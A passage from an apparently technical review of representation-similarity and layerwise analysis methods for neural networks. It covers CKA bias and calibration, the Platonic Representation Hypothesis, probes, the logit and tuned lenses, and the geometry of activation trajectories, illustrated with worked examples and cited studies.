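For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 becomes 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. To calibrate a best-match score, one applies the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recomputes all the pairs and keeps the highest score each time. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the highest is not enough, because scores calibrated that way still rose with depth in simulations with unrelated layers.

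Shuffling leaves the geometry of each layer intact, so the method works for any similarity measure. It assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if they come in groups, such as several sentences from the same document, the shuffle has to take the groups into account. A score above the threshold shows only that the layers share something, which could be as trivial as sensitivity to text length. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) addresses this separate problem by using regression to remove similarity that comes from the inputs themselves.

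Gröger and colleagues used their calibration to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they scale. As in the original test, they gave 1,024 pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and took the best score over all layers for each of 204 pairs of models. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. Over that range, the width effect goes from modest to severe.

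They also calculated a local score, mutual nearest neighbours, which is the fraction of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one layer that are also among its ten nearest in another. For n inputs and unrelated layers, this fraction is 10/(n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 here, regardless of the layers' width.

| Score | Correlation with language-model capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
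| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The apparent convergence therefore largely disappears from measures of overall geometry but survives in local neighbourhoods. More capable models match more closely in which inputs they place near each other. The distances between those inputs don't match, since a version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim of convergence in local neighbourhoods the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern with video models, but all the language models came from three fairly old families, BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA.

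### Correcting the estimate

For CKA in particular, one can correct the estimate without any shuffling. Much of the bias comes from the diagonal of each table of inner products, where an input meets itself. Those entries are large and positive however unrelated the layers are. The usual correction, which Nguyen and colleagues used for their heatmaps, sets both diagonals to zero. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the resulting tables and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, it replaces each HSIC term in CKA with

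$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

The first term compares the tables, and the other two perform the centering. The corrected score can fall slightly below zero. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and columns with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns, and the corrected score stayed near zero for all of them. By the approximation they cite, ordinary CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range.

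This correction is not enough when the data include only some of the neurons, as brain recordings do. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the corrected score is then too low. If two large populations of neurons are perfectly aligned and have effective dimension γ, recording Q neurons from each gives an expected score of about

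$$\frac{1}{1+(\gamma-1)/Q}$$

With 200 neurons and 300 effective dimensions, the estimated CKA is 0.40, although the true CKA is 1. Self-comparison is again the problem, this time because the denominator includes products of each neuron with itself. The paper's own estimator leaves out these products as well. It recovers the true value much better, but a small bias remains because CKA involves a square root and a division.

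Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, a paper from November 2026, prove that no estimator can eliminate this bias in general. CKA has no unbiased estimator, and neither does the squared Procrustes distance. They study a related quantity that does have one. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities, and the centered kernel distance (CKD) is the straight-line distance between them. Writing $\bar k$ and $\bar h$ for the two centered tables, in the limit of unlimited inputs and neurons,

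$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\langle\bar k,\bar k\rangle+\langle\bar h,\bar h\rangle-2\langle\bar k,\bar h\rangle$$

Each of the three terms has an unbiased estimator, and adding unbiased estimates introduces no new bias. Dividing them, as CKA does, generally would.

With M inputs and N neurons from each network, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/M + 1/N. For 10,000 images and 100 neurons, the sum is 0.0101. Using ten times as many images reduces it only to 0.01001, while doubling the number of neurons nearly halves it. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to use roughly equal numbers of inputs and neurons. The rate doesn't depend on the dimension of the inputs, so natural photographs don't necessarily require vastly more samples than simple patterns.

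CKD has the drawback of depending on scale, which CKA was designed to avoid. Doubling all the activations in both layers makes CKD four times as large. Xiong and colleagues claim only that CKD is easier to estimate accurately, not that it is a better measure of similarity.

### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

An accurate score can still have little to do with what a model does. Suppose again that the rest of the network uses only the first coordinate of each corner of the square from the earlier sections. Moving the opposite corners A and C up by 20, with B and D left where they are, changes none of the four answers, but CKA with the original square drops to 0.014.

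Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a general version of this. Choose a set S of inputs to leave in place and move all the others the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, CKA between the original activations and the altered ones approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

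where ρ is the fraction of inputs in S, $\bar x_S$ is their average activation, and γ is the effective dimension of the original layer. In the example B and D average to zero, so the limit is zero.

Moving a single input's representation can be enough to make CKA misleading. Because CKA ignores shifts common to all points, moving one point away from the others has the same effect as moving all the others away from it. As the point moves farther away, CKA between the original and changed representations approaches a limit. This limit is about 0.0005 for 10,000 inputs, 25 effective dimensions and an outlier that began at a typical distance from the center. An outlier in only one of two layers can therefore push their CKA almost to 0, even though an outlier in both can push it almost to 1, as in the previous section.

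Davari and colleagues also show that moving a whole class of inputs away from the rest can lower CKA even though the same linear classifier still works with the same margin. In trained networks, they used an optimization procedure to push CKA up or down with little effect on behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues recount that Davari's team could even choose the scores between several layers in advance. These manipulations were deliberate, and ordinary training may seldom produce anything so extreme. But the block structure that Nguyen and colleagues found, which depended on a few images with plain backgrounds, arose without anyone manipulating the scores.

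### Easy and hard features

A similarity score can also stay high when the model loses something it needs, which is a more worrying failure for anyone who wants to remove layers. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) found that CKA was insensitive to the removal of low-variance principal components, even when classifiers trained on the remaining activations became much less accurate. The obvious defence of CKA is that low-variance features are usually unimportant.

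Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested that assumption with a small network whose task they knew completely. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The network had two separate outputs:

- The easy output was the value of one particular input.
- The hard output was 1 if an odd number of four other inputs were 1, and 0 otherwise.

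After training, the network classified both the easy and the hard feature correctly every time on new data. The layer just before the output plays the same role for both features, since only a linear classification remains. But a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%.

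To check that the network used these small and large signals, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activations associated with a feature's two values and added multiples of it to the layer. This flipped the network's answers about that feature for every input. It didn't change the answers about the other feature unless the edit to the hard feature was extremely large. Flipping the hard feature took a smaller edit, as expected if its two values lie closer together. When they kept only the top two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

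Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and the variance devoted to it keeps growing long after accuracy has reached 100%. Training the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it. The rest arises because a network can compute the hard feature in several ways that aren't linear transformations of one another, so its variance is spread over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the imbalance disappeared.

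Similar imbalances appeared in transformers and image classifiers, although their direction sometimes changed. In some image tasks, the features that dominated one dataset did not dominate another. So although easy features tend to take up more variance, we can't infer how difficult a feature is from its variance.

The imbalance also affects comparisons between networks. The researchers used representational similarity analysis, a close relative of CKA that compares tables of distances between inputs. A network trained on both features scored as very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Two networks that both computed hard features could score as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Grouping these networks by similarity would put some of them with networks that cannot do their task.

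Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't fix this. In the small network, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to the two outputs, so an unweighted measure would consist mostly of noise.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case of the separation between geometry and computation. A toy version of one such scheme uses a secret number, such as 101. It encrypts a 0 or a 1 by adding a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. A 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and a 0 might become 0 + 4 + 505 = 509. Anyone who knows the secret number can decrypt the result by dividing it by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd (a 1) or even (a 0).

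Someone who doesn't know the secret number can still add the encrypted values, which gives 1,223. Its remainder is 11, which is odd, so the decrypted result is 1. Multiplying them gives 363,426, with a remainder of 28, which is even, so the result is 0. Addition computes "exactly one of these is 1" and multiplication computes "both are 1". These two operations are enough to build any logical circuit. Real schemes use far larger numbers and control the growth of the random part.

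At every step of a homomorphically encrypted calculation, the encrypted state contains the same information as the ordinary one, but the same bit can appear as many different numbers, with no simple pattern. A similarity score between the two versions could be near zero even though they compute the same thing. Nobody thinks trained networks encrypt their activations. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that a similar pressure for efficiency may be why real networks end up with simpler and more similar formats. The example shows that a computation can lack readable geometry, but it doesn't show that this is usual.

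### Testing the measures against behaviour

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues' *ReSi* (2024) is the most systematic attempt to measure how often networks with similar geometry behave differently, and how often those with different geometry behave alike. The benchmark applies 24 similarity measures to graph, language and vision models. Since there is no agreed true similarity between two networks, it uses two substitutes.

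For the first test, prediction, the researchers trained ten copies of a model with different random seeds and checked whether pairs with less similar activations also differed more in accuracy or in their answers to individual inputs. For the second, design, they trained groups of models differently and checked whether a measure scored models as more alike within groups than between them. In separate comparisons, the groups differed in whether their training labels were correct or partly random, how much an artificial clue in the training data gave away the answer, and how much data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples) they used. In the last test, the researchers checked whether layers further apart in a network scored as less similar.

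These are the results for ordinary linear CKA on one model and dataset in each field. Higher is better, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Language (BERT) | Vision (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy (correlation) | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Difference in individual predictions (correlation) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Random labels (separation of groups) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
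| Artificial clues (separation of groups) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation (separation of groups) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Distance between layers (correlation) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

CKA does best on the layer test, which resembles the test Kornblith and colleagues used when they first recommended it. It is much worse at predicting how models behave, and the other measures also predict behavior poorly. In these three examples, no measure's correlation with the difference in accuracy exceeds 0.42, partly because copies that differ only in their random seed tend to have similar accuracy, which leaves little difference to predict.

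No measure performs best across the whole benchmark. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for vision is Jaccard similarity, a rarely used score based on shared nearest neighbours. Small differences in how a measure is computed can also change its results. Two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first normalize the activations scored 0.49 and 0.86 at detecting random labels in BERT.

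The designed groups aren't a perfect standard either, because models trained in different ways might still learn the same thing. Five of the six tests also use only the last hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a similar measure called distance correlation for language models, but they want researchers to choose a measure that suits their question. For example, a measure's ability to tell early layers from late ones gives an engineer little reason to trust it for judging whether two models will give the same answers.

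### What high similarity guarantees

Biased measures do find real features. The small network above computed and used the easy feature, and networks that shared it scored as similar partly because they shared some of their computation. Cui and colleagues found that ordinary CKA and their corrected version both matched each layer to its counterpart in networks with different random starting weights, so CKA's success at that task did not depend entirely on the input statistics they removed.

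Mathematics also gives a reason to expect similar activations to support similar behaviour. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two layers similar if some chosen family of maps can extract from each layer everything about the input that the other contains. Suppose a linear map ψ turns the first layer's activations exactly into the second's, and a classifier h computes an answer from the second layer. Then applying ψ followed by h gives the same answer from the first layer. With maps in both directions, the two layers support the same answers to every question that the input determines.

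Networks that are similar in this sense function similarly, but dissimilar networks can too. For example, one network might keep the background colour of a photograph while another discards it, and both could still recognize the animal in the foreground.

Almudévar and Ortega tested whether the similarity between two layers predicts how well networks can be joined at those layers, using 12,459 comparisons across 58 image classifiers. They connected the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained map, a technique called stitching, and compared the combined network's accuracy with that of the second network. Their similarity score measured how much of the variance in each layer's activations a map could reconstruct from the other's, taking the lower figure. As the score approached 1, so did the chance that the stitched network kept at least 95% of the second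 network's accuracy, but many pairs with low scores could be stitched just as well.

CKA tracked the reconstruction score closely, with an R² of 0.937, but that result covers only simple fully connected networks. Almudévar and Ortega did not test transformers, and they describe CKA as an empirical stand-in for their score, with no proof that the two must agree.

Stitching may also overstate how similarly two networks function. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, cite earlier work in which networks that relied on different visual cues could still be stitched together. They instead train the connecting map on artificial images that the first network represents almost exactly like real ones. If the second network treats the artificial images differently, the map has to turn nearly identical inputs into different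 outputs, which is difficult. This method revealed differences between networks that ordinary stitching had missed.

The guarantee requires exact reconstruction, as the stretched square from the previous section shows. Deleting its second feature leaves CKA at 0.99995. The reconstruction score is still 0.990, because a linear map can recover 100 of the 101 units of variance. But any classifier that depends on the second feature is then right only half the time.

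None of the repairs described above helps. With hundreds of inputs at each corner, shuffled scores would be close to zero, so calibration would leave the 0.99995 almost unchanged, and removing the bias would also make little difference. The nearest-neighbour score is perfect too, because A's nearest neighbour is D and B's is C both before and after the deletion.

For a layer with one dominant feature and a second with r times its variance, deleting the second gives

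$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

CKA can therefore be 0.99 even after a network loses a feature with 14% as much variance as the dominant one. If other large features survive, CKA is even higher. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, the hard feature had about a tenth of the easy one's variance. By this formula, removing the hard feature completely would leave CKA at about 0.995 or above, even though the network would be guessing on half of its task. Pruned language models can also lose accuracy while keeping a high CKA.

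A score of exactly 1 rules out such a loss, because the two layers can then differ only in ways that preserve all information. The model's existing layers might still produce different outputs, as they did when the square was rotated by a quarter turn.

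## Probes and intermediate predictions read at each layer

CKA stayed at 0.99995 when a layer deleted the second feature of the stretched square. The accuracy of a probe trained to read that feature would have fallen from 100% to 50%, revealing the loss. But each probe follows only one property, which a researcher has to think of testing. A similarity score covers every feature at once, although it doesn't identify which ones changed.

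### From one probe to a curve

To follow a property through a network, researchers run labelled inputs through it, save the activations at every layer, and train a separate classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations. The probes are all of the same kind, and the network's weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations plus a constant, and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. The probing trajectory is the probes' accuracy on new inputs, plotted against depth. Alain and Bengio used such probes on image classifiers in 2016.

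A rising curve looks as if the network were gathering information about the property, but no layer can add information about the input. If Z is the property and I stands for mutual information (how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another), then

$$I(Z;X^{(l+1)})\le I(Z;X^{(l)})$$

because the network computes each layer from the one before and from nothing else.

The original square shows how accuracy can rise anyway. No weighted sum can separate A (1, 1) and C (−1, −1) from B (−1, 1) and D (1, −1), so a linear probe gets at most three corners right. If the next layer computes |x₁ + x₂|, which takes only two ordinary neurons, the result is 2 for A and C and 0 for B and D. The probe's accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, even though the layer has lost information by mapping A and C to the same point. A lookup table of the four corners could already have given the answer, and the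 layer only put it in a form that a linear classifier can read.

In a transformer, the data processing inequality applies to the activations of all tokens together, but a single token's activation can gain information from other tokens through attention. At layer 0, the activation for "bank" contains nothing about the preceding word "river", but a few layers later it may. So when a probe's accuracy at one position rises across layers, information may have arrived there or become easier for the probe to read, and we can't tell which from the accuracy.

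### Controls for probes

A probe with a hidden layer of two neurons could compute |x₁ + x₂| itself. It would score 100% on the square both before and after the layer, so the curve would be flat. Researchers therefore keep probes small, so that high accuracy reflects the network's computation rather than the probe's.

Even a linear probe can memorise a lot. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of d + 1 points, barring special arrangements such as three points on a line. With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 training inputs, it can fit random labels. Testing on new inputs catches only some of this memorisation, because words recur. A probe for parts of speech can learn that "table" is a noun and get it right in every new sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control that gives every word a random label, keeps that label fixed across sentences, and trains the same kind of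 probe on these labels. If the probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, most of its success could be memorisation.

Another control is to probe an untrained network with the same architecture. Layers with random weights still preserve much of the information in the input, so a probe may do fairly well on them, and only the accuracy above that level is due to the network's training.

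Neither control tests whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of simple geometric objects to three vision-language models with 7 to 11 billion parameters and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the best layer recovered nearly everything about the picture with near-perfect accuracy, including the number and colours of objects that the question didn't mention, though the position of the object in question was harder to recover. The model's final scores for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information that could change the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. Most of what the probes read therefore had little to do with the reply, although the model might have needed it for a follow-up question.

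To test whether a model uses a property that a probe detects, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. One method, amnesic probing, looks for the direction in the activations whose removal most reduces accuracy on a task. If erasing the direction that a probe relies on makes the probe fail but doesn't change the model's output, the model wasn't using the property in the form the probe detected.

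### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model comes with a linear classifier of its own, the output matrix $W_U$ that turns the last activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed applying it to earlier layers as well. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, the model's final scores are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(x^{(l)}+\sum_{k\ge l} f^{(k)}(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

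where Norm rescales the vector to a standard size. The logit lens leaves out the sum, which amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{(l)})=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x^{(l)})$$

It needs no training and no labels, and the property it follows is the model's own prediction.

The assumption fails badly if later layers add something to every input. In a simple example without normalisation, the first coordinate is the score for "yes" and the second is the score for "no". The lens reads an activation of (0, 2) as "no", with a probability of 88%. But if the later layers always add (3, 0), the last activation is (3, 2) and the model answers "yes" with a probability of 73%. The lens leaves out the same (3, 0) on every input.

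Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured this kind of error by comparing the logit lens's average prediction over many texts with the model's average output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The divergence between the average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) was 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

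Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(x^{(l)})=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l\,x^{(l)}+b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ represents what the later layers add on average, which is (3, 0) in the example. The matrix $A_l$ allows for layers that represent the same thing in different directions. If a layer stored evidence for "yes" in the second coordinate and for "no" in the first, $A_l$ could swap the two coordinates. Belrose and colleagues trained both to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final output. They did not train on the true next token, because that would have encouraged the lens to learn things the model hadn't.

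They also tested the lens by changing the model's activations. In one layer of Pythia-410M, they found the directions that most affected the lens's predictions, then replaced the activations' values along each direction with their average and ran the rest of the model. Directions with larger effects on the lens tended to have larger effects on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. The model was slightly more sensitive, since even directions that had almost no effect on the lens had some effect on the model's output.

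That is better evidence than most probes have. But $A_l$ is a large matrix trained to imitate the model's output, so it can perform some of the later layers' computation, at least the part that is close to linear. When the tuned lens gives the final answer at layer 10, that answer is predictable from layer 10, but the model may not have computed it yet.

### What the intermediate predictions look like

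Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models released between 2019 and 2024, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They describe early layers as guessing the next token and later layers as refining the guess. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early predictions.

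The ordinary logit lens shows the opposite, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the logit lens being unreliable there. They also retrained the tuned lens with the weight of "the" in the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still often the top prediction in early layers. This makes it unlikely that the lens simply learned common tokens faster than rare ones. However, a lens that could extract nothing from layer 1 would also do best by predicting common tokens every time, and it could do so with $b_l$ alone. The same curve would therefore appear whether the model itself favors common tokens in early layers or the lens falls back on them.

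Gupta and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions are more convincing because one of the tests doesn't use a lens. The tuned lens suggested that the model first ranks the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) highest and only later chooses among them. They then replaced the activation at one layer of a multiple-choice question with the activation at the same layer from a different task, judging whether a film review was positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when the swap was in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when the swap was in a late layer. The lens predicted the depth of this change well in three of the four models. It failed in Llama3-8B, where "neutral" stayed among the top tokens although it wasn't one of the options.

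Some tokens also become the top prediction at earlier layers than others. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. When the answer to a factual question was three tokens long, the first token became Pythia's top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12, presumably because earlier tokens make later ones easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City".

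Predictions don't always improve with depth. Belrose and colleagues gave three small models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. The tuned lens was most accurate at an early layer, and its accuracy fell to chance by the last layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) similarly uses the logit lens to find where a model counting characters loses the correct answer. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers can overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that the information those layers rely on may never appear as a top token. This warning applies to both lenses.

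### Laws of steady improvement

Several researchers have looked for a simple rule behind such curves. The best-known is from He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, who measured how well each layer of an image classifier separates the classes. Their score compares the spread of inputs around their own class average, $SS_w$, with the spread of the class averages themselves, $SS_b$:

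$$D=\mathrm{Tr}(SS_w\,SS_b^{+})$$

The plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, which replaces division when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. In one dimension, suppose two classes have averages of −1 and 1, and every input lies 0.5 from its class average. Then D = 0.25/1 = 0.25. If the next layer moves the averages to −2 and 2 without changing the spread within each class, D drops to 0.0625.

He and Su found that D falls by roughly the same factor at each layer. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the factor was 0.818, so D halved every 3.45 layers. Nineteen such steps leave about 2% of the starting value. The pattern was absent at the start of training, when D could rise with depth, and only began to emerge after 100 passes through the data. It describes D on the training images and does not directly show how D behaves on new ones.

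An earlier paper, *How deep is deep enough?* (2018), also measured class separation by layer. It reported that a similar score fell steadily with depth on simple images, even in networks that had never received class labels. Better separation in deeper layers therefore does not prove that a network is working on the classification. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) gives a theoretical account of the steady decline, but only for networks without nonlinearities.

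Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, object that as many networks violate the law as follow it. They trained small networks on handwritten digits while varying how nonlinear the neurons were and how much noise the training contained. The last layers did most of the separating when nonlinearity was strong and noise was low, and the first layers did when nonlinearity was weak and noise was high. The paper compares the network to a row of blocks joined by springs and pulled from one end. Without friction, all the springs stretch equally. Friction, which plays the role of nonlinearity, makes each spring stretch more than the one before it, by an amount equal to the friction divided by the stiffness. Shaking the blocks, which plays the role of noise, evens out the stretching.

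Networks that separated the classes evenly across layers also had the highest test accuracy. Shi and colleagues suggest using the curve to tune training, and in one convolutional network, increasing the noise both flattened the curve and improved accuracy. The geometry can therefore guide training as well as describe the network, although trying several noise levels and checking accuracy on held-out images would also find the best one.

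He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to language. They fitted a linear regression from each layer's activations to the next token and computed the share of variance that it failed to explain:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\sum_i (t_i-\hat t_i)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

Here $t_i$ is the number representing the i-th next token, $\hat t_i$ is the regression's prediction and $\bar t$ is the average. PR also fell by a nearly constant factor per layer in models from GPT-1 to Llama 3 and in two non-transformer architectures, RWKV and Mamba. The correlation between layer number and the logarithm of PR ranged from −0.983 to −0.997. The paper concludes that every layer contributes equally to prediction.

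This is a weak basis for such a strong claim. A token's number is only its index in the vocabulary, so the regression treats token 5,001 as almost correct when the answer is token 5,000, even if the two have nothing in common. Vocabularies are usually built by adding frequent pieces first, so the regression may partly be predicting how common the next token is. When He and Su shuffled the numbering, PR still tended to fall with depth, but the regular pattern blurred. The same happened when they used their older separation score or an unsuitable set of texts, and leaving out a normalisation step made the pattern noisier. For each model, they reported the result from whichever of eight text collections gave the strongest correlation.

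The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. The squares of the numbers 1 to 12 lie on a curve, but their correlation with the numbers themselves is 0.97. In GPT-1 the factor per layer was 0.993, which lowers the unexplained share by only about 7% over the model's 12 layers. Equal contributions would be hard to reconcile with experiments in which deleting later layers does little harm.

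### The middle layers

A model's best summary of a text often comes from an intermediate layer rather than the last. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested several families of models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, using the activations of every layer as inputs to 32 tasks such as classifying, clustering and ranking texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. This comparison somewhat favours intermediate layers, because the best of many is picked after seeing the results, while there is only one last layer. However, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews studies in which the match between language models and recordings of brain activity also peaks before the final layer.

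A likely reason is that the last layer is used to predict the next token, and much of what a text is about doesn't help predict it. He and Su's regressions are consistent with this, since activations from deeper layers predicted the next token better and identified the current one less accurately.

Skean and colleagues also measured how widely the tokens of a single prompt spread out at each layer. If $p_i$ is the share of the total spread along the i-th principal direction, their entropy is

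$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy is log 4, or about 1.39, for four equal directions and 0 for a single direction. Apart from centering, a variant of the same formula gives the logarithm of γ, the effective number of dimensions from the previous section. In models trained to predict the next token, the entropy dipped in the middle layers, while in BERT, which fills in missing words, it changed less.

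Other studies report that the intrinsic dimension of the layer cloud peaks in the middle layers. Intrinsic dimension counts the directions in which one can move while staying within the cloud. A circle drawn on paper spreads in two directions but has an intrinsic dimension of 1. Counting neighbours gives an estimate, because doubling the search radius catches about twice as many points on a curve, four times as many on a surface and $2^d$ times as many in $d$ dimensions. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) reviews work in which intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, around where abstract features of grammar and meaning emerge, and other work that stresses compression there. Both findings can be true, because the tokens of one prompt may bunch along a few directions while the activations of thousands of different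 prompts vary in more ways than before.

Gardinazzi and colleagues connect each prompt's representation to its nearest neighbours at every layer, then record how many layers the resulting clusters, loops and higher-dimensional holes last. In four 32-layer models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, they distinguish four phases: rapid rearrangement, a long stable stretch, a transition that refines the relations among prompts, and a last rearrangement before the output. Scaling or shifting all the representations together can't produce these phases, because it doesn't change which prompts are neighbours.

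### Length, curvature and convergence of paths

The same can't be said of most measures that treat an input's activations as a path. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, add up the distances between successive layers to get the path's length, and take the angle between one step and the next as its curvature:

$$\kappa^{(l)}=\arccos\frac{v^{(l)}\cdot v^{(l+1)}}{\lVert v^{(l)}\rVert\,\lVert v^{(l+1)}\rVert},\qquad v^{(l)}=x^{(l)}-x^{(l-1)}$$

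A path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) has length 2 and turns by 90°, or 1.57 radians. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) also divides a path's length by the straight-line distance between its ends. The ratio here is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, and for a straight path it would be 1. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses the inverse of this ratio, among other features, to estimate how uncertain a model is.

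Pandey and colleagues ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Prompts that required several steps of reasoning had longer paths and an average curvature of 0.71 to 0.83 radians, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for small changes of wording. The differences in curvature nearly vanished in untrained networks. The third measure, convergence, is the average distance from prompts in one category (such as animals) to prompts outside it, minus the average distance within the category. Convergence peaked at 0.41 to 0.58 in the middle-to-late layers, while the peak for random categories was 0.02 to 0.03.

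The reliability of such numbers depends on how researchers treat the norm of the activations, which grows roughly exponentially with depth in GPT-2. A path through (1, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 0) has length 7, and the last step accounts for 4 of that. Scaling every activation to norm 1 makes all four points coincide, so the path length becomes 0. Scaling can also add curvature. The points (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) lie on a straight line, but after scaling, the path through them turns by 0.55 radians.

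| Measure | Doubling every activation | Scaling each activation to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | doubles | can change |
| Turning angle | no change | can change |
| Length divided by straight-line distance | no change | can change |
| Convergence | doubles | can change |
| Cosine similarity of successive layers | no change | no change |

Pandey and colleagues computed convergence on activations scaled to length 1, so growth in activation length can't explain the rise in convergence. They define path length on the unscaled activations, so the longest vectors contribute most to it. Path length also includes any shift common to all inputs, which was usually larger than the token-specific movement in Quemy's measurements.

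There are also two other reasons to repeat the results before anyone builds on them. For prompts about a single word, the paper uses that word's activation, but for longer prompts it averages over tokens, so the groups may differ in more than difficulty. The paper also reports that the two senses of words like "bank" end up 5.6 times as far apart in GPT-2 as they began, but the caption of the corresponding plot gives 6.5 times "in mock data".

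Some papers use "curvature" to mean the angle between successive tokens at a single layer. Skean and colleagues use it this way, as does *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026). *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) measures how much this angle shrinks between the first layer and later ones. This curvature describes the path of a text through one layer, and it can change independently of the curvature of one input's path through the network.

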